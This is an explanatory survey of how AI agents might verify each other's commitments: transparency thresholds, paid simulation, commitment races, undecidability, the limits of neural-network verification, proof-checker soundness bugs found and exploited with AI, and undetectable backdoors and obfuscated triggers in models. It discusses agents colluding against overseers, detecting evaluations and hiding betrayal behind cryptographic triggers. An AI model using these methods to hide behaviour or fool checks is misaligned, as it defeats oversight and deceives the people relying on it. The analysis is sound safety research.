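A can make the search harder by choosing its test at random after B has handed over its program. B then can't prepare for the exact test, but it can still try variants of its program on similar tests and submit the one that does best on average. If A only watches how B behaves on some inputs, B can behave differently on all the others. Duclaux and colleagues note that such testing deters cheating only when B can't tell the test inputs from the real ones, and they connect this to the worry that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

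### How much partial information is enough

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much cooperation different amounts of information can support. In their model, a program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's text. It works out which of them it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their probabilities add up to at least α, its level of caution.

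The transparency level *t* is the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits (three yes-or-no questions), so *t* = 0.5 means 1.5 bits remain. The researchers used behavioural signals, which tend to be poor at distinguishing programs that act alike, and syntactic signals, which tend to be poor at distinguishing programs whose code looks alike. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

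| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at *t* = 0.47. At *t* = 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium outcome, and every simulated population evolves towards it. These figures assume one answer to the open question in logic that left nine pairings of programs unsettled. Under the other answer, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

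The tolerable share of cheaters gives A a way to choose its caution. It should ask for a confidence of at least 1 − *q*, which is one third with the standard payoffs and 99.8% when betrayal costs 1,000. The experiments tested nothing between 0.9 and 1, but the last two rows of the table suggest that high-stakes deals would need something close to full transparency. The real requirement is probably harsher still, because the programs came from a list of eight that everybody knew, and B couldn't write a new program designed to resemble a trustworthy one. (The study's own concern is that AI agents might collude against the people overseeing them, in which case designers would want to keep transparency below the threshold.)

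Agents can also cooperate when they see only a noisy score for how different their policies are (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*). In one example, each agent cooperates if the score it sees is no higher than its own threshold. The score is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The payoffs are the standard ones, except that defecting on a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5.

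If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.8 to defect more often. The gap of 0.2 now raises both scores, so A cooperates with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8. A's average payoff falls to 2.8, because the change also makes A visibly different from B, and B cooperates less in response. This protection again depends on the size of the temptation. If we raise the payoff for defecting against a cooperator back to 5, A can lower its threshold to 0.75 and get 3.125, so thresholds of 1 are no longer an equilibrium.

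How often agents of this type can cooperate also depends on how the noise is distributed. When mutual cooperation is worth 2 and defecting on a cooperator is worth 3, they can still cooperate all the time if the noise is spread evenly over a range, but at most half the time in equilibrium if it follows a bell curve.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any outcome full transparency can support, there is a measure of similarity with only two values that can support it too. But they tailor the measure to the outcome, so that it shows a match only when both agents have submitted exactly the intended policies. This is close to CliqueBot, except that a third party compares the policies. More natural measures can reduce the number of equilibria to choose from. In symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, and under some conditions on the measure, there is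 a single best equilibrium, and it gives both players the same payoff.

Learning to cooperate was harder. Neural networks that started from random policies and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting against each other. They reached partial cooperation only after being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies. The agents also need a reason to believe the score. That reason might come from a mediator or from evidence that both agents were built on the same code, but in either case someone has to verify it.

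### Paying for inspection

So far we have assumed that A always acts on an alarm. But if A is certain that B is honest, it will treat any alarm as an error and deal anyway. B can foresee this and cheat. Similarly, *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reports that a player who commits first loses the whole advantage of doing so if the other player's view of the move is even slightly noisy. A can avoid the problem by running a program that fixes its response to an alarm in advance. Otherwise, A has reason to act on alarms only if there is enough real cheating.

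The same balance arises when inspection is perfect but costs money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it isn't, Bobble takes the full $150,000. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI beforehand and see what it will do.

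If Alice never simulated, Bobble would cheat, but if she always did, Bobble would always be honest and she would be wasting her money. In the equilibrium where they do business, she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble, who cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. In another equilibrium, Bobble usually cheats, Alice walks away, and neither gains anything.

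The five sixths is the detection rate from the formula at the start. In thousands of dollars, T is 150, R is 25 and P is 0, so (T − R)/(T − P) = 125/150. This rate doesn't depend on the price of simulating. The price determines how often Bobble cheats, because Alice will pay $7,000 to simulate only if doing so saves her at least that much on average, and each betrayal costs her $100,000. If the price fell to $1,000, she would simulate as often as before and Bobble would cheat 1% of the time. If it rose above $20,000, simulating would be worthwhile only if Bobble cheated so often that Alice would do better to walk away.

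Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation makes a better outcome possible for both players if it lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount and lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle (leaving aside certain ties between payoffs). Their model assumes that the simulation is perfectly accurate, even about the simulated player's random choices, and that only one player can simulate the other. If two agents inspected each other, both would have to spend resources on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deal is worth R − P = 2 to each agent, so neither should spend more than that on checking. Leskelä likewise expects that the feasibility of commitments will often depend on whether the gains from cooperation justify the effort of verifying the commitments, and that this effort will be much smaller for some pairs of agents than for others.

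### What the inspected agent gives away

An agent that lets others read it may reveal things they can use against it. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two partners can start a business that is worth 100 to each. One of them keeps their share in an account with a four-letter password. Guessing it is hopeless because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. But if the other partner can easily simulate the account holder, they can learn the password and take the money. The account holder foresees this and declines to start the business, so both would be better off if simulation took too much effort to be worthwhile. In purely competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never benefit the simulated player. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also lists the need to reveal strategies or source code as a practical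 obstacle to conditional commitments.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, propose that agents disclose private information only if certain conditions are met. They show that this sometimes makes full cooperation possible when unconditional disclosure can't.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only B knows which. A strong B has a 0.8 chance of winning a war, and a weak B has a 0.2 chance. A strong B therefore expects 70 from war and will accept no less than that, while a weak B expects 10 and will accept 10. If A offers 70, it keeps 30 for certain. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts, which leaves A with 90, and a strong B fights, which leaves A with 10 on average. Offering 10 is worth an average of 50 to A, so A offers 10, and half the time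 there is a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

A strong B could show A its war plans to prove its strength. But suppose seeing the plans would let A prepare for them and cut B's chance of winning to 0.5. War would then be worth only 40 to B, so A would offer 40. B does better to keep its plans secret and fight, which is worth 70 to it.

Now let B's program disclose the plans only to a program that will respond with an offer of 75, whatever it learns from them. If A submits such a program, a strong B gets 75 instead of 70 and A gets 25 instead of 10. A would still like to go back on the offer once it has seen the plans, so B has to inspect A's program before disclosing anything. Conditional disclosure therefore protects secrets only if the agents can already verify some commitments. It also means that B must be able to check A's program without A first having to reveal secrets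 of its own. (Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing anything else, might help with this.)

### Races to commit first

The more reliably A can read B's commitments, the more B gains by committing before A does, like the first driver in a game of chicken to throw out the steering wheel. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this could push agents into committing too early.

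His argument is about agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in. It will also give in to credible threats unless it is worried enough about its reputation. So it wants to make its own commitments before it learns about anyone else's. The order that matters depends on how much each agent knows about the others when it commits, and this may differ from the order in time.

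An agent that commits early does so in ignorance. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs, A and B, each resolve to punish anyone who tries to bully them, but they disagree about which demands are fair. A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have hoped for. B uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose there are 100 units to divide and B can use at most 50. A's standard gives A about 67 and B about 33, while B's standard gives them 50 each. Each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war even though both meant to be fair.

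Kokotajlo argues that even such capable agents might not foresee this, because they would have to stop and think first, and an agent that does so risks learning about a rival's commitment before it has made its own. He answers the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people by arguing that AIs could bind themselves just by changing their code, that their threats would be more credible, and that some might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation.

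He isn't certain that the problem is big. It depends on agents giving in to the commitments they learn about, and an agent known to ignore threats gives its rivals less reason to hurry. It might also help to have a waiting period during which agents can withdraw their commitments after seeing what others have announced. But agents could then race to commit to how they will act when the period ends.

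### Threats and offers

Leskelä argues that better verification helps trade more than extortion, because most ways of verifying an agent's intentions require some work from the agent doing the verifying. A has a reason to do that work if B is offering it a good deal, but can refuse if B is threatening it. Leskelä compares this to human contracts, which a kidnapper can't use to bind himself to killing the hostages if nobody pays. B could still bind itself in private, but this would be unwise. A would have no more reason to give in, and B might have to carry out a punishment to its own detriment and gain nothing.

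Leskelä makes an exception for simple mechanisms, such as a weapon that fires automatically when a sensor is triggered. The target can understand these at a glance, so it gains little protection by refusing to inspect them. Simple mechanisms work well for destructive threats but are too crude for most trade agreements, so they favor threats over offers, the reverse of more elaborate verification.

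An agent that wants to trade may also find it difficult to refuse to look at another agent's threats. To check B's promise not to attack, A has to examine whatever controls B's weapons, which is also where a threat to use them would be. If A can verify the promise only by reading all of B's code, it will also learn of any such threat.

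## Undecidability and the cost of proving how a program behaves

To check a promise against B's code, A has to work out from the text what the program will do. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single method can do this for every program. But B may want A to succeed and can choose a program that is easy to check, so some writers are wrong to conclude from Turing's result that nobody could ever verify a superintelligent agent.

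### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether any given program halts, meaning it eventually stops, or runs forever. Suppose a program H could do this for every program. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then runs forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. A yes-or-no question about programs, such as whether they halt, is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program.

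Whether an agent will ever defect is also undecidable. For any program M, we can build an agent that keeps its promise every day and runs one more step of M every night. If M ever halts, the agent breaks its promise the next morning. The agent defects if and only if M halts, so a verifier that could always tell whether an agent will defect could also solve the halting problem.

The logician Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. The proof uses the same trick. Let *q* be a program that has the property, and suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks it (if not, the two roles are swapped). Given M, we can write a program that first runs M and then, if M halts, does whatever *q* does.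 This program has the property if and only if M halts. As Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, the theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text. For example, an algorithm can count the lines of any program.

So no verifier can handle every program, always answer, and always be right. A verifier that may answer "don't know" is still possible. For example, A could accept only programs that contain no instruction for contacting a shipyard. A would then never accept a program that orders a warship, but it would also reject many programs that would never order one.

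A deadline also makes the question decidable. If the promise is to build no warships this century, the agent that runs M at night will run at most 36,525 steps of M, and A can run those steps itself in an instant. But if B computes 10¹⁸ steps per second, it will take about 3 × 10²⁷ steps in a century. To check B by brute force, A would need as much computation as B will use in that time, and would have to know in advance every input B will receive.

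### Promises that are true but have no proof

A could instead ask for a proof that B will never defect. But in any fixed proof system that proves only true statements, some agents that never defect have no such proof. If they all had one, A could take an agent like the one that runs M at night and alternate between running it for one more step and checking whether one more text proves that it never defects. A would eventually either see the agent defect or find a proof that it never will, so A could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This is a version of the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

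For example, an agent might search for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic and defect only if it finds one. Almost all mathematicians believe that there is no contradiction, which would mean that the agent never defects. But Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this agent is safe. PrudentBot's stronger system can prove this immediately because it assumes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. However, there are other safe agents that the stronger system can't prove safe.

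This limit would rarely hinder an honest agent, which has no reason to make its promise depend on an unsolved problem in logic. If B did so anyway, A would lose little by refusing to deal with B.

### Three arguments that superintelligence can't be verified

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible. They imagine a program that runs a machine T on an input I and then harms humans. This program harms them if and only if T halts on I, so no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will harm anyone. To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any machine, and that its input is the state of the world, which could contain any program.

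The theorem is correct, but it doesn't follow that a given superintelligence is unverifiable. An agent that can simulate any machine need not act on the results. Suppose B sends its simulator's output through a gate, a small program that never passes on an order for a warship. B can still simulate every machine, and A can prove that no such order will get through by examining only the gate. The assumption does support the narrower claim that nobody can predict, in every case, the behavior of an agent that carries out whatever program it is given.

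Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment also requires it to allow every harmless action, which makes the task much harder. A guard that blocks every action it can't prove harmless would prevent harm without solving the halting problem, but it would also block some harmless actions.

They compare the task to recognising "busy beavers", the tiny machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. In 2016 there were still about 40 machines with only five states that nobody had managed to prove run forever, and a superintelligence would be vastly more complicated. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. People were able to solve these particular cases even though the general problem is undecidable.

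*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) draws the milder conclusion that designers should build agents from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify arbitrary agents afterwards. The paper imagines an agent that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verifier approves it, and behaves well otherwise. Any verifier that must answer yes or no gets this agent wrong. But the error is harmless if the verifier approves only when it has a proof. It then rejects the agent, which goes on to behave well, and A only misses a deal with a partner designed to defeat the verifier.

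Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one particular finite machine is safe, but he objects that an agent can't be certified across all possible finite hardware. He bases this on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement holds in all finite structures. A doesn't need certification across all hardware, though, since B will run on one machine that both agents can specify. Gumbau Mezquita demands it because B might rewrite itself into some other configuration, but that is a problem with later changes rather than with the program A is inspecting.

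He also argues that no verifier can be sound (never wrong when it approves), complete (able to approve every safe agent) and efficient. For a single finite machine, this relies on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no efficient algorithm. The preprint claims that verification would take exponential time in the worst case, but the conjecture rules out only efficient algorithms as defined here. The three properties still conflict after this correction, but A and B can do without completeness as long as the verifier can approve the programs they want to run.

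### Writing a program so that others can check it

Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss verification of restricted classes of programs, arguing that superintelligent machines will be written in languages that can express any computation and will take in the state of the world through powerful sensors. But a language that can express unverifiable programs can also express verifiable ones. The operating-system core seL4, for instance, is written in the general-purpose language C and has a formal proof of correctness. Engineers have used it to secure unmanned military helicopters.

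B can also do the hard part of the work for A. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe to run. Between A and B it would work like this:

1. A publishes a rule, and a procedure that turns any program's text into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the program obeys the rule.
2. B writes its program, applies the procedure to it, and proves the resulting statement.
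3. B sends A the program together with the proof.
4. A works out the statement again from the program's text and checks every step of the proof.

A doesn't have to trust B, because a false proof will contain a step that fails the check. If B alters the program, the statement to be proved changes too, and the old proof no longer works unless the new program obeys the rule for the same reasons. Finding a proof can take a huge search, but B knows why its own program works, and the time A needs to check the proof grows roughly with its length. Undecidability is no obstacle because A only has to check proofs, and it refuses to deal if B can't supply one.

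Melo and colleagues show how to extend this to programs too complicated to analyse. A neural network proposes an output, and a separate judge program checks it. If the judge accepts the output, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. The system therefore returns only outputs the judge accepts, however the network works, so the proof only has to cover the judge and the few lines of code around it.

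This works only if the network always finishes, so that the judge has something to examine. A feed-forward network always finishes because it passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, but an agent that keeps feeding a network's outputs back into it may run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, and argue that halting makes other properties decidable too.

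Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to make its behavior decidable. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs another program M for *n* steps, and defects if M has halted by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever defects means deciding whether M halts, which is the halting problem. A step counter helps because it sets a fixed limit on the number of steps. An agent limited to *k* steps can read at most *k* symbols of input, so there are only finitely many cases to check.

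### Finite machines and exponential checks

Every real computer has finite memory, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. A machine with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has 2ⁿ possible states, so within 2ⁿ steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A could therefore find out whether B halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps, but this is impractical because even a single kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸ states.

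Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer exhaustively takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need a still bigger one to check it. Size is less of a problem than time, since agent A could simulate agent B and count its steps with about twice B's memory. But to check each other this way, A would need more memory than B and B would need more than A, which is impossible.

A smarter method might not need to visit every state, and for neural networks we know something about how good such a method could be. In a common type of network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive (the unit is "on") or 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to linear formulas that are easy to check, but 1,000 units have about 10³⁰¹ combinations of on and off.

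A construction in Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows why there is probably no efficient way around this. It starts with a logic puzzle that has *n* yes-or-no variables and *m* conditions, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Wurm turns the puzzle into a network with *n* inputs and 4*n* + 2*m* + 1 further units. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of conditions those inputs satisfy. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the whole numbers they round to. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 conditions gives a network with 1,201 further units, whose output never reaches 400 if and only if the puzzle has no solution. An efficient algorithm for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle efficiently, and with them every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer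 scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, in which case a superintelligence couldn't find one either.

Checking whether B's network has a backdoor, meaning behaviour that only a secret input brings out, can be harder still. Wurm shows that if the trigger has to be built from a fixed set of values, this problem is one level above ordinary verification in the standard ranking of hard problems. Unless different levels of that ranking turn out to be equally hard, A can't solve it with any reasonable number of ordinary verification queries. Uncertainty about the weights also makes verification harder. Networks whose units only add up their inputs are easy to verify when the weights are exact, but hard when the weights are uncertain, for instance because radiation might flip bits in memory.

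These results are about worst cases, so particular networks may be easy to verify, and B has a reason to build one that is. But A can't assume that a network is easy to verify just because nobody designed it to be hard. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that exact verification stays hard in the worst case even when random noise disturbs every weight.

### How large a network current tools can verify

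Most verification tools work with bounds instead of exact values. They start with the range of inputs the promise covers and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. If the final range contains no forbidden output, the promise holds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates how such bounds become too loose. If *a* and *b* each lie between −1 and 1, then *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* each lie between −2 and 2. Their sum is 2*a*, which also lies between −2 and 2, but adding the two ranges gives a range from −4 to 4.

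Such errors grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges like these for part of the calculation, the bounds were off by up to 6 for a four-layer network and up to 792 for a six-layer network. Better methods track how the values depend on the original inputs. If the bounds are still too loose, a tool can split the problem into two cases, for example one where a certain unit is on and one where it is off, and keep splitting until every case is settled. This always gives an answer eventually, but the number of cases can double with each unit.

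Eleven teams entered their tools in an annual competition for this kind of verification in 2026. In a typical task, the tool had to prove that an image classifier would give the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given one. Tools earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for a wrong one. In their report on the contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

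At the larger end, *Veriphi* (2026) reports tests on a network with about 106 million weights that plans cargo logistics for Airbus. For four of ten sample problems, the tool verified that the network's answer was robust to changes of up to 5% in the problem's details. It took 2.6 seconds per problem on average. Kimi K2, the model that wrote programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, has about a trillion weights, nearly 10,000 times as many. Each proof also covers only inputs close to one sample problem, whereas a promise never to build warships covers every situation B might meet.

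Language models are especially difficult to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified only one behaviour at the scale of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The behaviour was closing a quotation that the text has opened, and the proof was about a component that the researchers had built and added, not the mechanism the model had learned.

Most proofs also describe a slightly different network from the one that runs, because they treat weights and outputs as exact numbers, while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues note that when an output is very close to the limit, rounding can decide whether it counts as a violation. Tools that check the actual software avoid this problem but can handle much less. In the benchmark of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), these tools did best on single components, such as one layer, and solved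 less than 10% of the tasks on whole networks.

Humans made all these tools, and superintelligent agents would surely have better ones. These agents could also train their networks to be easy to verify, which the owners of today's large models have had little reason to do.

### What an agent gives up to stay provable

Making the whole agent provable could make it much less capable. Limiting how fast a network's output can change with its input makes the network easier to verify. But according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), training language models under such a limit makes them less accurate, and the resulting guarantees still cover only very small changes to the input. Melo and colleagues' step counter would prevent an agent from solving problems that take more steps than the counter allows. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an agent that must prove each action safe before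 taking it will have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long.

B gives up less capability with a gate, because the network behind it can be as capable and opaque as B likes. B loses only the outputs that the judge wrongly blocks. If the promise is about warships, those might be a few orders for unusual cargo ships. But a promise that restricts almost everything B does, such as never to act against A's interests, would send nearly every decision through the judge, and B could then be little more capable than the judge allows.

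How much B should be willing to lose depends on what the deal is worth. Suppose being provable reduces whatever B earns by a fraction *c*. With the standard payoffs, B gets 3(1 − *c*) from cooperating and 1 without a deal, so the deal benefits B as long as *c* is below two thirds. The loss B can accept is much smaller if it also has to compete with agents that have made no such promise.

### Stating the promise precisely

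A proof needs a precise statement to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if we could mathematically define the correct output for every input, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. The properties that tools verify today are much simpler and mostly set limits on a network's outputs for a given range of inputs.

B's program only reads sensor data and sends messages, so to prove that "B will build no warships", A and B would need a mathematical description of which messages lead to a warship. If the description lists known warship designs, B can order a ship of a new design. If it covers every ship with gun mounts, B can order cargo ships and add the guns later. The agents could use a neural network to recognise warship orders, but then they would have to verify that network too.

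They could avoid much of this difficulty with a broader rule. "The program sends no messages to any shipyard" is easy to state and prove, but this simpler rule also makes B do without merchant ships. Any rule they choose still relies on some unproven assumptions about the context, such as that ships come only from shipyards.

### Errors in the proof checker

A also has to trust the program that checks B's proof. A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one such bug could let B "prove" that any program keeps any promise.

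In 2026 Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for bugs in proof checkers and found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, one of the most widely used. The developers fixed them, but others have turned up since. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in a database of software flaws, describes another way to prove a contradiction in Rocq. The command meant to list a proof's hidden assumptions does not flag the proof, and the entry lists no fix.

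Stérin's search found no soundness bugs in the kernel of Lean, the language that Duclaux and colleagues used. But in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with the help of AI. Lean accepted it because it exploited an error in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the underlying bug. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list several more soundness problems, including one that OpenAI's internal models had found. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different false proofs that exploited it.

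Errors outside the kernel can also lead a proof checker to accept an invalid proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a flaw in a function that cuts up text. The security company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Honest mathematicians are unlikely to exploit these bugs by accident, so the bugs give little reason to doubt the results of Duclaux and colleagues. But B might look for bugs on purpose, as it might look for flaws in any test it can run in private.

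A false proof is harder to get past several checkers than one, but as with repeated inspections, it may still get past them all. Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean, accepted one of the false proofs that had fooled the official kernel. It didn't share the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but the Lean project warns that a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in the official kernel and an external checker, and Kumar demonstrated this with nanoda.

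A could also write its own checker and keep it secret until B has handed over its proof. This does not disadvantage an honest B, because a valid proof will pass any checker that applies the agreed rules correctly.

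## Hidden behaviour that inspection cannot find

If B can't prove that its program keeps the promise, A has to search the program for a planned betrayal. B can use cryptography to make that search fail, even when A can read every line of code and every weight.

### A trigger that A can see but not find

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Hash functions turn any text into a string of fixed length. Programmers rely on them to be one-way, and nobody has yet reversed the good ones.

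Suppose B picks a secret codeword of 256 random binary digits, hashes it, and stores the resulting 512 digits in its program. The program hashes every message it receives. If the result equals the stored value, the program starts the shipyards, and otherwise it keeps B's promise. A can understand every line of this program and still not find the codeword. The codeword has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values, so a machine that tried 10³⁰ per second would need more than 10³⁹ years to try them all.

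But A can see the check and refuse to deal with B. B might reply that the check is a dummy and the stored value is 512 random bits. If so, the shipyards would almost certainly never start, because at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2⁵¹² possible values are the hash of a codeword. A can't tell a dummy check from a real one, but it loses little by refusing to deal in either case. B therefore has to hide the check itself to get a deal.

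Researchers have built something similar into language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), one earlier design contains a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights, though the design doesn't fully hide the backdoor's existence.

### Obfuscation

Ideally, someone who reads an obfuscated program would learn nothing that they couldn't have learned by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for every program. Their proof uses a program that contains two secret strings. Given the first string, it returns the second. Given the text of another program, it runs that program on the first string, and if the output is the second string, it prints both. Someone who can only run the program will never guess the first string, so they learn nothing. But anyone who has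 its text, however scrambled, can give the program that text as input and read off both strings.

This doesn't help A much, because B can use a weaker kind of obfuscation. Take any two programs of the same length that behave identically. With indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two an obfuscated text came from. This may not sound like enough to hide anything in particular, but it can hide B's check. Compare three programs, padded to the same length:

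1. The first keeps its promise on every input.
2. The second contains the check, but with a random stored value that matches no codeword.
3. The third contains the check with the hash of a real codeword.

The first two programs behave identically, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The second and third differ only in the stored value. If no efficient test can distinguish the hash function's outputs from random strings, nobody can efficiently tell those two apart either. Cryptographers can build such a hash function from any one-way function. An inspector therefore cannot efficiently distinguish the obfuscated third program from the obfuscated first, even though the third will start the shipyards on command.

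For a long time, cryptographers did not know whether this kind of obfuscation was possible. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed it from well-studied assumptions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it is still far too slow to use. But superintelligent agents might find a faster version.

### Undetectable backdoors in neural networks

A neural network can contain hidden behaviour without looking obfuscated. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a network for deciding on loans. The network is accurate, but the firm keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the network approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

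A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered network from an honestly trained one more than negligibly better than by guessing. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only query the network, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for algorithms that see the weights.

Their first theorem is that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a black-box undetectable backdoor. Someone who has the weights but not the key can't efficiently find an input on which the tampered network differs from the original, even after seeing other such inputs. However, they might notice that something was added to the network, just as A noticed the check in B's program.

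The white-box theorems cover far fewer networks, those with one hidden layer that computes random features of the input using random numbers that training doesn't change. The cheating trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with these random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then detect the tampering, even given all the weights and the training data. One version of the theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables.

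An undetectable backdoor is worse for A than one that A's test often misses, because the test flags cheaters as often as it flags honest agents. If it flags each with probability *f*, then under the standard payoffs an honest agent gets 3(1 − *f*) + *f* on average and a cheater gets 5(1 − *f*) + *f*. The cheater therefore does better unless A rejects everybody.

We can conclude little about large modern networks from these white-box results. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that a pre-trained network has many layers, and that nobody knows the exact distribution its weights come from. The key may also give its holder little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network better than those found with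 the key.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, remove the restriction to one hidden layer. They prove that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for networks of any depth, whatever the training method. They assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and that honest makers obfuscate their networks before releasing them, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. The result extends to language models, given a way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

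### Networks that even unlimited computing can't tell apart

All these theorems are about efficient algorithms. Bogdanov and colleagues proved in July 2026 that some backdoors would be almost undetectable even with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, which turns a long list of numbers into a much shorter one.
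- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences beyond certain limits.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The key only lets its owner change any input into a different one that the network treats as almost the same. In one example with pictures of clothing, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than a picture of another ankle boot. If A used such a network to compare satellite images of B's shipyards, and B held the key, B might be able to hide a real change. Unlike the firm in the loan example, B could not use the key to choose any output it liked.

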